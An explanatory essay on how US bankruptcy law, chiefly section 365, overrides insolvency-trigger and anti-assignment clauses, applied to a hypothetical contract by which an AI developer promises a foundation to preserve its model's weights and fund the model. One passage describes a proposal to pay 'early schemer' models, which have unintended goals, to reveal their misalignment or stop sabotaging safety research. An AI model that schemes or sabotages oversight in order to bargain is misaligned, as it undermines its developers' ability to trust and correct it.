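# How US bankruptcy law overrides insolvency-trigger and no-transfer clauses, and what that means for promises made to AI systems

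## What happens to a company's contracts when it goes bankrupt

Bankruptcy in the United States is a federal court process for people and companies that cannot pay their debts. It either sells off the debtor's assets or gives the debtor time to reorganise, and both affect everyone who has a contract with the debtor. Most of the rules on these contracts are in Section 365 of the Bankruptcy Code (Title 11 of the United States Code). A contract may contain an *ipso facto clause*, which ends or changes it because a party is insolvent or in bankruptcy, or an *anti-assignment clause*, which forbids, penalises or sets conditions on transferring it to someone else. Section 365 overrides most such clauses when the bankrupt company wants to keep the contract or pass it to a buyer.

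Congress enacted the core of this law in 1978, and it usually applies to leases, licences and supply agreements. It may soon also apply to promises made to AI systems. Some AI safety researchers want AI developers to make binding promises to their own models, for instance to set money aside for them. Such a promise might have to last for decades, and in that time the developer can fail or be sold. A careful drafter would want the promise to survive either event, and would probably use the kinds of clause that section 365 overrides.

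### The estate and the people who run it

A bankruptcy case starts with a petition to the court, usually filed by the company. Creditors can also file one against the company, but if it objects, they generally have to prove that it is not paying its debts as they fall due. Under GovInfo's *Case Administration* (2024), part of the federal government's official edition of the Code, creditors can force only a "moneyed, business, or commercial corporation" into bankruptcy. This excludes charitable foundations and perhaps nonprofit AI developers.

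Companies mostly use one of two chapters of the Code. In Chapter 7, a company stops operating and a trustee sells its assets (Contreras 2022, *Bankruptcy and Insolvency Issues*). In Chapter 11, it keeps operating while it works out a plan for its debts, and the creditors and the court must approve the plan. A failing AI developer with customers, staff and valuable models would probably start in Chapter 11, though that can also end in a sale of the whole business.

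Either way, the filing creates an *estate*, which consists of all the debtor's property and rights at that moment, "wherever located and by whomever held", in the words of section 541 in GovInfo's *Property of the estate* (2011). The estate includes patents, copyrights, licence rights and lawsuits. An AI developer's estate would also include its contracts and the weights of its models, which are the files of learned numbers that a model needs to run. Training material from IWIRC, an association of insolvency professionals, describes an unfinished contract as both an asset and a liability, since the debtor has a right to the other side's performance and owes its own.

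In Chapter 7 the trustee runs the estate. In Chapter 11 there is usually no trustee, and the company's existing management stays in charge as the *debtor in possession*. Section 1107 gives the debtor nearly all of a trustee's rights and powers. The Senate report printed beneath that section in GovInfo's *Title 11—Bankruptcy* describes the debtor as "in the shoes of a trustee in every way". So in Chapter 11, the company's managers normally use the powers that the Code gives to "the trustee". Under section 1104 in the same edition, a court must replace them with a trustee for fraud, dishonesty, incompetence or gross mismanagement, or when a trustee would serve the interests of creditors and the estate. Such appointments are rare, according to the federal judiciary's guide, U.S. Courts' *Chapter 11*.

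The people who made a promise to an AI system could therefore well be the people who decide, in bankruptcy, whether to keep it. By then, their duty will be to get as much as they can out of the estate for the creditors. Under that duty, a promise the company made out of conscience or long-term prudence has no special standing.

### The automatic stay

The *automatic stay* takes effect the moment the petition is filed, without a judge's order. Section 362(a) (GovInfo text) halts lawsuits over debts from before the filing, collection efforts, the enforcement of liens, and any act "to exercise control over property of the estate". A contract is property of the estate, so the stay can also block the other party from ending it.

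In *Computer Communications v. Codex* (1987), which Contreras recounts, Codex, an equipment buyer, had signed a technology development and purchase agreement with Computer Communications that treated bankruptcy as a default. Two days after signing, Computer Communications filed for Chapter 11, and Codex gave notice that it was terminating under the bankruptcy clause. The federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit held that Codex had violated the automatic stay by terminating without first asking the bankruptcy court for permission. One ground for permission, according to the Justice Department's *Civil Resource Manual 61*, is that the debtor could not lawfully keep or transfer the contract.

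The stay has limits. In *United States v. Inslaw* (1991), the Justice Department had obtained case-tracking software from Inslaw, which later filed for bankruptcy. The department kept using the software and installed it in 23 more offices. Inslaw argued that this amounted to control over its trade secrets, and two lower courts agreed. The appeals court for the District of Columbia reversed. It reasoned that Congress wanted to stop creditors from tearing the estate apart in a scramble for assets, and that someone who already has disputed property does not violate the stay merely by refusing to accept the debtor's view of who owns what. The stay therefore restricts a party that has to take something from the estate much more than one that obtained it before the filing, which should concern anyone relying on a promise to hand over model weights after a developer fails.

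### Assuming, rejecting and assigning

Section 365 covers leases and *executory contracts*. The Code doesn't define "executory", but the 1978 Senate report, reprinted by CustomsMobile, describes these as contracts on which both sides still have something left to do. A loan note usually doesn't qualify, because the lender has already paid out and only repayment remains. Courts often apply a stricter test, which the Fourth Circuit stated in *Lubrizol v. Richmond Metal Finishers* (1985). Under that test, both sides must have so much left to perform that a failure by either would be a material breach, excusing the other from performing.

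In *Lubrizol*, fairly limited duties were enough to meet this test. Richmond had licensed a metal-coating process to Lubrizol. It still had to tell Lubrizol about patent suits and defend them, give notice of other licences (and match any lower royalty), and cover certain losses. Lubrizol had to report its use and pay royalties. The court found the contract executory. Contreras asks students whether any intellectual property licence is *not* executory by these standards, and it is hard to think of many.

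If a developer promises to pay an AI system money and gets nothing further in return, the arrangement looks like the loan note. The person holding the promise has an ordinary claim for money, and there is no contract for the estate to keep.

If a contract is executory, the estate can *assume* or *reject* it, subject to the court's approval. Business Law Today's *Mission Accomplished* (2019) gives the working rule that the estate should assume the contract if future performance would be profitable for the estate and reject it if not. If the estate assumes the contract, it must keep the whole contract, including its own promises to the other side.

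Rejecting a contract means declining to perform it. Under section 365(g) this counts as a breach, and if the estate never assumed the contract, the law dates the breach to just before the bankruptcy filing. The counterparty (the other party to the contract) therefore has a claim for damages that is treated as a debt from before the bankruptcy. That claim generally ranks with other unsecured debts, so the counterparty often recovers only a fraction of its face value.

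Rejection does not undo the contract, however. The Supreme Court settled this 8–1 in *Mission Product Holdings v. Tempnology*, a trademark case, in May 2019. According to the summary on SCOTUSblog's case page, rejection has the same effect as a breach outside bankruptcy, so it cannot take back rights that the contract already granted. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that a rejection "breaches a contract but does not rescind it", as quoted by the news service Reorg. The trademark licensee could therefore keep using the mark. Roughly, a counterparty keeps the rights it already has but loses most of what it was still owed.

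The estate can also *assign* a contract, which means assuming it and then transferring it to a third party, who performs from then on. FindLaw's *Debtor Liable for Obligations Excluded from Assignment Of Collective Bargaining Agreement* explains that outside bankruptcy, a company that transfers a contract without the other side's consent remains liable if the new party fails to perform. Section 365(k) frees the estate from liability for any breach after the transfer, so the counterparty has to rely on a new party it did not choose.

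In Chapter 11, the debtor can normally wait until the court confirms its plan to decide whether to keep or reject a contract, though the counterparty may ask the court to set an earlier deadline. In Chapter 7, the trustee has 60 days to decide on most contracts, unless the court allows longer, and doing nothing counts as rejection.

### The order in which section 365 works

Much of Section 365 concerns shopping centres, timeshares and other special cases. Five subsections matter most here, and they are discussed below in the order they appear in GovInfo's text.

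Subsection (a) grants the power to assume or reject a contract. Under subsection (b), a debtor that has defaulted can assume the contract only if it cures the default or shows that it promptly will, compensates the counterparty for its actual financial losses, and gives *adequate assurance* that it will perform in future. The debtor need not cure a "default" that consists only of its own insolvency, its bankruptcy filing or the appointment of a trustee, so the counterparty cannot demand a cure under a clause that merely defines bankruptcy as a breach.

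Subsection (c) bars the debtor from assuming or assigning some contracts, mainly contracts to lend it money and contracts where the law outside bankruptcy lets the other party refuse to deal with anyone but the debtor.

Subsection (e) limits ipso facto clauses, which depend on the debtor's insolvency, the bankruptcy filing or a trustee's appointment. Once the case has begun, nobody may terminate or modify an executory contract, or any right or obligation under it, solely because of such a clause. Subsection (f) lets the trustee assign a contract despite an anti-assignment clause, meaning a term that prohibits, restricts or conditions the transfer. The trustee must first assume the contract, and there must be adequate assurance that the new party will perform. Here the assurance is required even if the debtor never missed a payment. Subsection (f) also disables terms that would end or change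 the contract because of the transfer.

Suppose a debtor is three months behind on a contract and has a buyer who wants to take it over. Before the debtor can assign the contract under (f), it has to deal with the arrears under (b). If (c) forbids the debtor to assume the contract, the buyer cannot take it over. Congress meant to remove the counterparty's power to walk away, and the counterparty's main protection along this route is performance. According to the House and Senate reports on the bill that became the Code, courts should make sure that the counterparty receives "the full benefit of his bargain" when a trustee assumes a contract.

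### A promise to an AI system

One reason to write a contract for the benefit of an AI system is that the developer may want something from the system. *Making deals with early schemers*, a proposal from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, considers a model that has goals its developer never intended but is too weak to have much chance of taking control. The developer could offer to pay the model for cooperating, for example by revealing its own misalignment or no longer sabotaging safety research. The model has to believe the offer, but it has good reason to doubt it, because most of the payment might come years later, once people can check whether the model kept its side. A contract would help, but AI systems are not legal persons and cannot go to court to enforce one, so somebody who can must hold the promise for them. Redwood Research suggests a foundation whose board represents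 the model's interests, so that the model mainly has to trust the foundation and not the company. The group concedes that the legal system isn't set up for this and that binding the board might be pretty hard, so a lot depends on choosing board members who care about the job.

The following contract is invented, and it is deliberately simple. An AI developer promises a foundation, the model's *representative*, that it will keep the model's weights for 20 years and will pay $2 million a year into a fund for the model's interests. In return the foundation licenses its evaluation software to the developer. The licence is non-exclusive, meaning that the foundation can license the same software to others. The contract has three *protective clauses*:

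1. If the developer becomes insolvent, the agreement ends and the developer must hand the foundation a copy of the weights.
2. The developer may not transfer the agreement or the weights without the foundation's consent.
3. If control of the developer changes, the foundation may terminate the agreement.

We assume that this contract is executory. That is fair if the foundation has to maintain and support the software while the developer has to store the weights and pay, since the court in *Lubrizol* found a contract executory when the duties were hardly heavier. A court might disagree if the foundation's only remaining duty was not to sue the developer for using its software.

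Suppose the developer files for Chapter 11 after five years, with all its payments up to date. The weights and the contract both belong to the estate, and the stay prevents the foundation from seizing a copy of the weights. If the evaluation software is worth less to the business than $2 million a year plus the cost of storage, the managers have good reason to reject the contract. The fifteen unpaid years come to $30 million before any discount for early payment. If unsecured creditors in the case receive ten cents on the dollar (an invented figure, like the rest), a claim for the full amount would bring the fund $3 million. The promise to keep the weights is even harder to turn into a claim, because the foundation never expected to earn anything from them, and it isn't obvious how much money would make up for their deletion.

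If the software is worth more than that, the estate will want to keep the agreement or sell it with the business. The foundation will want to know whether any of its three clauses can prevent either.

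## Clauses triggered by insolvency

Ipso facto ("by the very fact") clauses like the first of the foundation's three appear in almost every kind of contract, according to BCLP's *Enforceability of "Termination on Bankruptcy" or Ipso Facto Contract Clauses*, a law firm's guide. One typical clause in the guide ends the agreement, without notice, if either party enters insolvency proceedings, hands over its assets for the benefit of its creditors or stops doing business. Companies want such clauses so that they can leave a business partner that may soon be unable to perform, and so that they can stop a bankrupt partner from keeping only the contracts that turned out well for it.

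### The three triggers and the rules around them

The ban on ipso facto clauses, in section 365(e)(1) of GovInfo's text, covers clauses triggered by the debtor's insolvency or financial condition at any time before the case closes, by the start of a bankruptcy case, or by the appointment of a trustee in the case or a custodian before the case begins. A custodian could be a receiver whom another court has put in charge of a failing company's property.

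"Financial condition" covers more than insolvency. A clause that lets a customer terminate if its supplier's cash falls below six months' expenses would probably fall under the ban, even if the supplier could still pay every bill. The ban also protects each right and obligation separately, so it would block a clause that left the contract in place but, solely because of insolvency, doubled the price the debtor pays or moved the debtor to the back of the queue for payment.

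Section 365(b)(2) excuses the debtor from curing defaults of these three kinds. As BCLP points out, a debtor can't easily cure its insolvency or undo its filing, so without this exception it could rarely keep a contract that defined bankruptcy as a default.

In 1994 Congress added a fourth item to that list. A debtor can assume a contract without paying a penalty that the contract imposes for breaking a nonmonetary obligation, meaning a duty to do something other than pay. A term that charged an AI developer $5 million for every missed safety evaluation might fall under this provision if the court saw the sum as a penalty rather than a fair estimate of the loss.

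Section 541(c)(1) applies to all the debtor's property, not only contracts and leases. According to the text on GovInfo, property enters the estate despite any agreement or law that restricts its transfer. It also enters despite any provision that depends on one of the same three triggers and would forfeit, modify or end the debtor's interest, or give somebody else an option to do so. Without this rule, a company could agree that its patents would pass to a favoured investor when it became insolvent, and its other creditors could not be paid from them.

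The rule covers some unusual property. The Eleventh Circuit (2026) considered how it applied to a member of a rap group who had filed for Chapter 7 about twenty years before signing a notice to reclaim the copyrights in the group's albums. Nobody had mentioned the right to reclaim them in his bankruptcy, but section 541(c)(1) applies whether or not anyone lists the property.

*Protecting Valuable Estate Interests through the Unenforceability of Ipso Facto Clauses* (Martin, 2018) describes *In re Eustler* (2017), in which a company's shareholders had agreed that if one of them went bankrupt, the others could buy that person's shares. When one did, the others tried to buy his shares, which would have given them a majority and put his job at risk. The court refused to let them. The debtor needed the income from that job to make the payments in his bankruptcy plan.

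However, according to the legislative notes under section 541, any limits on the debtor's interest in property also apply to the estate's. For example, when a company holds property in trust for someone else, the estate gets only the legal title and the beneficiary keeps the benefit. So a court has to decide whether a clause takes away something the debtor owned or describes something the debtor never fully owned. Judges in New York and London disagreed on this question after Lehman Brothers failed.

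### What Congress changed in 1978

Before the Code, the law generally protected these clauses, as the Senate and House reports reprinted by CustomsMobile acknowledge. But in *Queens Boulevard Wine & Liquor v. Blum*, a 1974 case that Martin cites, the Second Circuit was concerned that enforcing such a clause would frustrate the purpose of bankruptcy law. Still, a company that filed before 1978 had no statute to rely on and could lose its most valuable lease or licence by filing.

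Both reports briefly explain that Congress made the change because ipso facto clauses often get in the way of rehabilitating the debtor. Letting the trustee keep or assign the contract can help with the debtor's "rehabilitation or liquidation", and the ban covers companies that are closing down as well as those that might survive. A lease at half the market rent is worth money even to a company that is closing down, because a trustee can sell it and pay creditors with the proceeds. Martin notes that contracts are often the only significant assets a debtor has left.

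Lawyers still write these clauses nearly fifty years later. Contreras collects several explanations from bankruptcy experts: habit, the possibility that the clauses are valid in other countries, and the chance that Congress will change the law. The experts also suggest that less formal signs of insolvency might be a safe trigger, because the Code prohibits only termination triggered by a bankruptcy case. This is right only before a filing, when section 365(e) doesn't stop a counterparty from acting on signs of insolvency. After the filing, insolvency is itself one of the listed triggers, and describing financial trouble more vaguely doesn't avoid the ban.

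Including an ipso facto clause also carries little risk, because a court that refuses to enforce one usually strikes only that clause and leaves the rest of the contract intact. The First Circuit did this in 1995 with a partnership agreement that took away a bankrupt partner's right to manage.

### Ending the contract before the filing

The ban starts when the bankruptcy case does, so if a counterparty finishes terminating the contract even a day earlier, the estate generally has no contract to assume. BCLP gives this as a reason to include an ipso facto clause despite the ban. Even a counterparty that would rather keep the contract can use the threat of termination to renegotiate, or to obtain a guarantee or a bank's letter of credit while the debtor can still provide one.

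The termination has to be complete before the debtor files for bankruptcy, though. If the contract requires thirty days' notice and the debtor files on the tenth day, the contract would end after the case had begun and solely because of the insolvency clause, which section 365(e)(1) forbids.

The debtor has most of the advantages in this race because it knows its own finances and usually chooses the filing date. Contreras offers a sample clause that requires each party to report its own insolvency promptly. A company days from filing has little reason to comply, because damages for failing to give notice would only add to its unsecured debts.

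Terminating a contract before the other party files for bankruptcy may still leave the termination open to challenge. A trustee can sometimes recover property that an insolvent company gave up for too little in return, under the law of fraudulent transfers. An October 2013 article in the American Bankruptcy Institute's journal discusses treating the termination of a contract before bankruptcy as such a transfer. The risk is greatest when the contract was worth a lot to the debtor and the debtor received nothing for losing it.

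### Triggers other than insolvency

The word "solely" in section 365(e)(1) leaves room for clauses that depend on what the debtor does. *In re Lee West Enterprises* (1995), which BCLP describes, concerned a group of car dealerships whose manufacturers could end the franchises if the dealer stopped opening during normal business hours or ceased to be a going concern. The dealer became insolvent, filed for bankruptcy and temporarily closed. The trustee, who wanted to sell the franchises, argued that the closure clauses were really about insolvency. The bankruptcy court disagreed and let the manufacturers terminate. They had relied on the closed showrooms rather than the dealer's finances, so the clauses were not ipso facto clauses, even though insolvency had presumably caused the closure.

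A missed payment works in the same way. "If you fail to pay us" describes a breach of the contract, while "if you generally fail to pay your debts" describes a financial condition. A clause triggered by a missed payment is still of limited use in bankruptcy, because the stay prevents the counterparty from acting on it without the court's permission, and because the debtor can pay what it owes and assume the contract.

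A counterparty may have a stronger position if the developer has breached a safety duty. For example, a developer might promise to have outside experts test every model before release, then release one untested. It could not cure that default, because any later test would come after the release. Section 365(b)(1) excuses debtors from curing nonmonetary defaults that are impossible to cure, but only under leases of real property. Read literally, the section could therefore stop the developer from assuming an ordinary contract after a serious breach of this kind, which would help the counterparty only if it wanted the contract to end.

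Martin reads *In re Yates Development* (1999), a dispute about a clause that raised the price of some land, as meaning that a clause escapes the ban if something other than bankruptcy could also have triggered it. That seems too generous as a general rule, because anyone could then avoid the ban by adding an unrelated second trigger. It makes more sense to look at the event the counterparty actually relied on.

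Courts have also refused to enforce terms that never mention insolvency. In *Thorpe Insulation* (2012), an asbestos distributor had settled with one of its insurers and promised not to transfer any claims connected with the settlement. It later filed for bankruptcy as part of a plan to pay asbestos victims through a trust, and the plan involved transferring claims against the same insurer. The Ninth Circuit held that the promise could not prevent this, because it amounted to waiving the Code's protection in advance. The court reasoned that otherwise "astute creditors would routinely require their debtors to waive".

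### When an insolvency clause comes back to life

The ban suspends an ipso facto clause but does not delete it. According to the reports in CustomsMobile, the clause is "merely made inapplicable during the case" and can apply again to a new insolvency after the case closes. For example, a developer might file for bankruptcy in 2030, assume a contract and leave bankruptcy, with the court closing the case in 2032. If the developer becomes insolvent again in 2035, the counterparty may use the clause. But if the developer files again before the counterparty has finished terminating, the ban applies again. The revived clause therefore helps the counterparty mainly between the new insolvency and the new filing, or if the second failure ends in a receivership and never reaches bankruptcy court.

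Another exception covers property that the estate does not want. Under section 554 of the Code, a trustee may abandon property that is a burden or has little value. In *In re Bell* (1981), one of Martin's examples, the trustee had abandoned a van that secured a loan, and the lender could then use its insolvency clause to reclaim the van. An AI developer's estate might also abandon an old model's weights if no buyer wanted them and storing them cost money.

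Congress also exempted some contracts. Section 365(e)(2) lets insolvency clauses take effect in contracts to lend to the debtor and in contracts that the law does not let the debtor transfer. The Fifth Circuit interpreted this exception in *Mirant*. Other sections protect these clauses in financial contracts, and the Lehman litigation tested the section on swaps.

### Lehman Brothers and the bankruptcy of a related company

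Lehman Brothers Special Financing, a subsidiary of the investment bank's holding company, had swap agreements with companies set up to sell notes to investors. Swaps are contracts to exchange payments that depend on an outside event. A pool of collateral secured both the subsidiary and the noteholders. The subsidiary had first claim on it, but if the subsidiary defaulted, the noteholders moved ahead. A bankruptcy filing by the parent, which guaranteed the subsidiary's payments, also counted as a default. The parent filed on 15 September 2008 and the subsidiary on 3 October. In the first dispute to reach judgment, the notices terminating the swaps went out on 1 December.

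Judge Peck (2010), in *Lehman Bros. Special Financing Inc. v. BNY Corporate Trustee Services Ltd*, held that the noteholders could not move ahead of the subsidiary in the order of payment. His first ground was that nothing in the contracts changed that order automatically, and the steps that would have changed it came after the subsidiary's own filing. The subsidiary still had first claim when it filed on 3 October, so that claim became part of its estate.

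Peck also reasoned that the ban would have applied even if the parent's filing had changed the order in September. The Code refers to the commencement of "a case", and Congress had considered and dropped wording that would have limited this to a case "by or against the debtor". Peck treated the filings of the Lehman companies as a "singular event", so the subsidiary could rely on its parent's bankruptcy. He knew of no earlier ruling like it, expected controversy, and left future courts to decide how closely related two companies must be for one to rely on the other's filing.

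The English courts had just reached the opposite result on the same notes. CCBJ's *Enforceability Of Subordination Provisions In Synthetic CDOs* describes England's anti-deprivation principle as the counterpart of the American ban. The Court of Appeal in London found that the subsidiary had not been deprived of anything, because its first claim had always depended on its not defaulting. The parties had chosen English law for their contracts, but Peck declined to follow the English judgment because the English courts had not considered the US Code. BNY, which held the collateral, now faced two contradictory rulings.

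In 2016 Judge Chapman of the same New York court disagreed with much of this in *Lehman Bros. Special Financing Inc. v. Bank of America National Ass'n*. She held that only the bankruptcy filing of the company that had signed the contract counted. Where noteholders' trustees had terminated swaps in the 18 days between the two filings, the change in payment order was already complete and could stand. The National Law Review reported that she expressly declined to adopt the heavily criticized "singular event" theory.

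Chapman also looked at how each contract defined the subsidiary's priority. Some gave it first claim and took that away on default. Others, as BCLP explains, gave nobody priority until the swap ended, then set the order according to who had caused it to end. She held that these terms were not ipso facto clauses, because the subsidiary had no priority to lose. This is very close to the argument that had succeeded in London. It rewards careful drafting, perhaps too much, since two contracts can give creditors the same result when only one of them breaks the rule.

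Chapman's last ground was the safe harbour in section 560, which preserves a swap party's right to liquidate, terminate or accelerate a swap because of the other side's insolvency. Congress created such exemptions to keep financial markets stable. Peck had held that section 560 did not apply, partly because the payment terms in his case were outside the swap agreement. Chapman held that "liquidation" included paying out the collateral in the agreed order. A district judge upheld her decision in 2018, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Second Circuit Rules that Provisions in Lehman CDOs Setting Payment Priorities* (2020), and the Second Circuit did so in August 2020. The appeals court held that the safe harbour protected the payments even if the terms were ipso facto clauses, according to Justia's summary, *Lehman Brothers Special Financing Inc. v. Bank of America N.A* (2020). The law firm Kramer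 Levin concluded that this effectively overruled Peck's 2010 decision on the safe harbour.

The safe harbour was enough to decide the appeal, so the disagreement about related companies remains. Chapman's view seems better, because the ban starts with "the commencement of *the* case", which most naturally means the debtor's own case, and because Peck limited his conclusion to Lehman's circumstances. BCLP advises that a clause tied to a guarantor's insolvency will avoid the ban. It also cites a 1985 exception, *Peaches Records & Tapes*, in which a tenant and its guarantor filed on the same day and the court combined their cases and treated them as one debtor.

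Related companies often file together, which leaves a counterparty no time to act between filings. Peck was convinced that the 18-day delay between Lehman's filings would never have happened if the group had had time to plan. Ordinary licence and service agreements also have no equivalent of the safe harbour for swaps.

### Is the ban a good rule?

The best reason for the ban is that a company's contracts are often worth more together than apart. Suppose a business is worth $50 million as a going concern and $20 million in pieces, and it can't operate without five of its contracts. If all five counterparties could leave on insolvency, each could demand a share of the extra $30 million for agreeing to stay. If each demanded $10 million, the total would exceed the $30 million, and the business might close even though everyone could have gained from keeping it open. If only one contract were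 essential, its counterparty could take most of the $30 million at the other creditors' expense.

*Bankruptcy's Cathedral* (2019) discusses a related theory, Thomas Jackson's "creditors' bargain" of 1982. On that theory, bankruptcy law is useful because it stops creditors from making a run on a failing firm and makes them negotiate instead. A counterparty that ends a valuable contract at the first sign of failure acts much like a creditor who takes the firm's machines before other creditors arrive.

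*Section 365, Mandatory Bankruptcy Rules and Inefficient Continuance* (Che and Schwartz 1999) argues that the ban on enforcing ipso facto clauses makes it easier for insolvent firms to continue bad projects. Courts can't always measure damages accurately, and an insolvent firm can exploit their mistakes to keep a solvent party in a bad deal. An enforceable ipso facto clause would let that party leave.

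In a hypothetical example, a customer has agreed to pay $10 million on delivery for a software system. The developer goes bankrupt when it still needs to spend $6 million to finish. The system will be worth $9 million to the customer if the developer survives to maintain it, and $5 million if it doesn't.

| Result of finishing the system | If it is worth $9 million | If it is worth $5 million |
|---|---|---|
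| Developer | +$4 million | +$4 million |
| Customer | −$1 million | −$5 million |
| Both together | +$3 million | −$1 million |

If the system is worth only $5 million and would cost $6 million to finish, the project should stop. With an enforceable ipso facto clause, the customer cancels and the project stops. Under the ban, the customer must either complete the purchase, losing $5 million, or break the contract and pay damages. If the court measures the developer's lost profit correctly, damages are $4 million, so the customer breaks the contract and the project still stops. But if the developer persuades the court that finishing would have cost only $4.5 million, damages rise to $5.5 million. The customer then loses less by completing the purchase, and the developer spends $6 million on a system worth $5 million.

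The customer can allow for this when it signs. If this outcome has a 10% chance, it costs the customer $500,000 on average, so the customer will offer $500,000 less for the system. The developer's side gains only $400,000 on average. Together, the two sides lose $100,000 on average, and the companies can't agree to avoid that loss because the ban is mandatory.

The same table also shows that enforcing the clause can waste money. If the system is worth $9 million, the customer still loses money by going ahead, so it would also leave in this case if the clause were enforceable, and $3 million would be lost. The two sides could avoid that loss by renegotiating, since any price between $6 million and $9 million is better for both than stopping. Bargaining can also prevent waste under the ban. When the system is worth only $5 million, the customer could pay the developer between $4 million and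 $5 million to give up the project. Each rule wastes money only when the parties fail to make a deal, and the choice of rule mostly determines who has to pay whom.

A lot therefore depends on how well people bargain with a bankrupt company. *A Structured Renegotiation Theory of Corporate Bankruptcy* argues that contracts can't provide for everything that happens in financial distress, and that parties then threaten not to cooperate in order to extract better terms from each other. It concludes that bankruptcy law has to supply a solution. The example of the five counterparties supports this, because one refusal is enough to stop the deal. Che and Schwartz's objection is harder to dismiss when there is only one customer and one supplier.

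Defenders of the ban can also argue that insolvency clauses harm people who never agreed to them. The customer and the developer may both be happy with such a clause, but when it takes effect, part of the loss falls on employees, small suppliers and people with injury claims. In Peck's view, the ban applies whatever the market expected, because it preserves property for all the creditors. The argument about harm to outsiders is less persuasive for banks, which can read a borrower's contracts and charge more for the risk.

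The customer may also have some protection under the ban, because a developer that has defaulted owes it adequate assurance of future performance. If the contract included maintenance, the customer can object that a failing company won't provide it, but it can't object merely because it expected the developer to stay in business.

The ban also gives a nervous counterparty a reason to leave early, because it can use its clause only before the bankruptcy filing. Several early departures could cause the failure that the counterparties all feared. Even so, Che and Schwartz's argument supports only a right to leave a bad deal, not a clause that gives one party the debtor's property on insolvency. Such a clause would benefit that party at the other creditors' expense whether or not the deal was bad.

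## Clauses that forbid or penalise transfer

One of the foundation's three clauses forbids the developer to transfer the agreement without the foundation's consent. Outside bankruptcy, this would normally let the foundation veto any buyer. In bankruptcy, section 365(f) removes that veto. It also defeats many clauses that don't mention consent but make a transfer expensive or unattractive.

### What section 365(f) overrides

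Section 365(f)(1) overrides clauses that restrict or condition an assignment as well as those that prohibit it, so a clause can be unenforceable even if it leaves a transfer possible. The U.S. Code's *Executory contracts and unexpired leases* also overrides restrictions in a law, except for laws of the kind described in subsection (c). A state statute that merely backed up the foundation's clause would therefore not make it enforceable.

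In a 1987 *Memorandum Opinion* on a supermarket lease, Judge Yacos read section 365(f)(1) as invalidating these clauses only for transfers in a bankruptcy case. On that reading, the clause stays in the contract, and a buyer who later wanted to transfer the agreement would presumably need the foundation's consent.

Section 365(f)(3) also bars anyone from terminating or modifying the contract, or any right or obligation under it, because the trustee has assigned it. The rule is meant to stop clauses under which the buyer "receives a different agreement than the debtor had", according to an earlier ruling quoted by the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Middle District of North Carolina in *In re E-Z Serve Convenience Stores, Inc* (2003). A higher price is enough to make the agreement different. *Increased Rent Provision as an Anti-Assignment Clause*, by the law firm Dechert, describes a lease whose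 formula would have raised the monthly rent on assignment from $23,265 to $33,000. The bankruptcy court refused to enforce the increase, and the district court agreed.

Counterparties have tried to avoid the rule by tying termination to another event that accompanies the transfer. In *In re Crow Winthrop Operating Partnership* (9th Cir. 2001), the owner of an office complex had a contract to run the parking and common areas on its neighbour's land. The right ended if the owner no longer owned the offices. After the owner's bankruptcy plan transferred both the offices and the contract to a buyer, the neighbour sent termination notices. It argued that the right had ended because the offices had changed hands, not because the contract had been assigned. The court looked "beyond the literal wording" and struck the clause. In theory the owner could have assigned the contract and kept the offices,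 but parking rights are worth little to someone who doesn't own the building. The buyer could rely on section 365(f) even though it had not challenged the clause when the bankruptcy court approved the transfer, because the section applies automatically.

The foundation would face the same argument if its agreement ended whenever the model's weights changed owners. A promise to preserve weights isn't much use to a company that doesn't have them, so a court could easily treat the agreement and the weights as a single package.

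### Rights, duties and the release of the debtor

Lawyers distinguish between assigning a right and delegating a duty. A company that is owed money can assign the right to collect it, and the person who pays is rarely worse off. A company that owes work can often delegate it, but the quality of the work may then change. In Adams Drafting's *The Bankruptcy Code's Effect on a Drafter's Ability to Restrict Assignment*, Ken Adams, a specialist in contract drafting, objects to saying that a party assigns "a contract", because the party is assigning its rights under the contract. The Code uses "assign" more broadly, covering both rights and duties. When the developer's estate assigns the agreement with the foundation, the buyer gets the right to use the evaluation software and takes on the duties to pay $2 million a year and store the weights.

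Some duties are too personal to delegate. *Executory Contracts under 365*, an article in the American Bankruptcy Institute's journal, gives the example of a heavy metal festival having to accept Barbra Streisand in place of a bankrupt Metallica. Courts are much less willing to find this kind of duty in an agreement between companies. In July 2026, the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Northern District of Texas considered in *In re Genesis Healthcare, Inc* (2026) whether contracts to own and manage a nursing home were personal. Under Maryland law, that depended on whether they required "rare genius and extraordinary skill". The judge found no evidence that the debtors were "the Shakespeare or Rembrandt of the nursing home world". The contracts named no individual who had to do the work, and staff had come and gone for 33 years. By the same reasoning, a company could probably transfer a duty to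 store files.

Section 365(k) releases the estate from liability for breaches after the contract is assigned, so the counterparty loses a valuable claim. According to *Executory Contracts under 365*, a counterparty whose contract the estate has assumed has a first-priority claim against the estate, ahead of ordinary unsecured creditors. Suppose a buyer takes over the foundation's agreement, pays for two years and then stops. Under section 365(k), the foundation can pursue only the buyer. Without that section, it could also pursue the estate, which might pay the claim in full.

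Creditors have a good reason to want this release, because if the estate remained liable for the last fifteen years of the agreement, the trustee would have to hold back money in case the buyer defaulted, and the creditors would have to wait for it. In the Third Circuit's decision *In re Fleming Companies, Inc* (2007), Judge Chagares gives the release as the reason the buyer must provide adequate assurance that it will perform.

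The estate's release from liability matters most to a counterparty that chose the debtor for its character. A counterparty owed only money is no worse off if the buyer pays. But the foundation may have signed with this developer because its managers seemed to care what happened to their models and would have looked after the weights even when nobody was checking. The foundation loses those managers when the contract is transferred. The seller also has less reason to choose a buyer carefully, because the estate is no longer liable if the buyer fails to perform.

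### Disguised restrictions

Few modern disputes concern a plain ban on transfer, because lawyers know it will fail. The harder cases involve clauses that allow a transfer on terms unfavourable to the estate.

Courts have been strictest with clauses that give the counterparty a share of the sale price. Haggen, a grocery chain, filed for bankruptcy in 2015 and sold the lease of one store. The lease entitled the landlord to half the net profit on any assignment. The landlord had evidence that it obtained this right in 1993 in exchange for accepting a fixed minimum rent instead of the usual annual increases. In *In re Haggen Holdings, LLC*, the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware held that this history was irrelevant because the clause made payment a condition of assignment, and the Code overrides such conditions. The court listed earlier cases in which landlords had lost claims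 to 50%, 80% and 100% of the profit, and one in which a seller had lost a transfer fee of 4% of the amount outstanding. The landlord had found no case enforcing such a clause. The Third Circuit affirmed in a 2018 opinion by Judge Cowen, also titled *In re Haggen Holdings, LLC*, which does not bind later courts.

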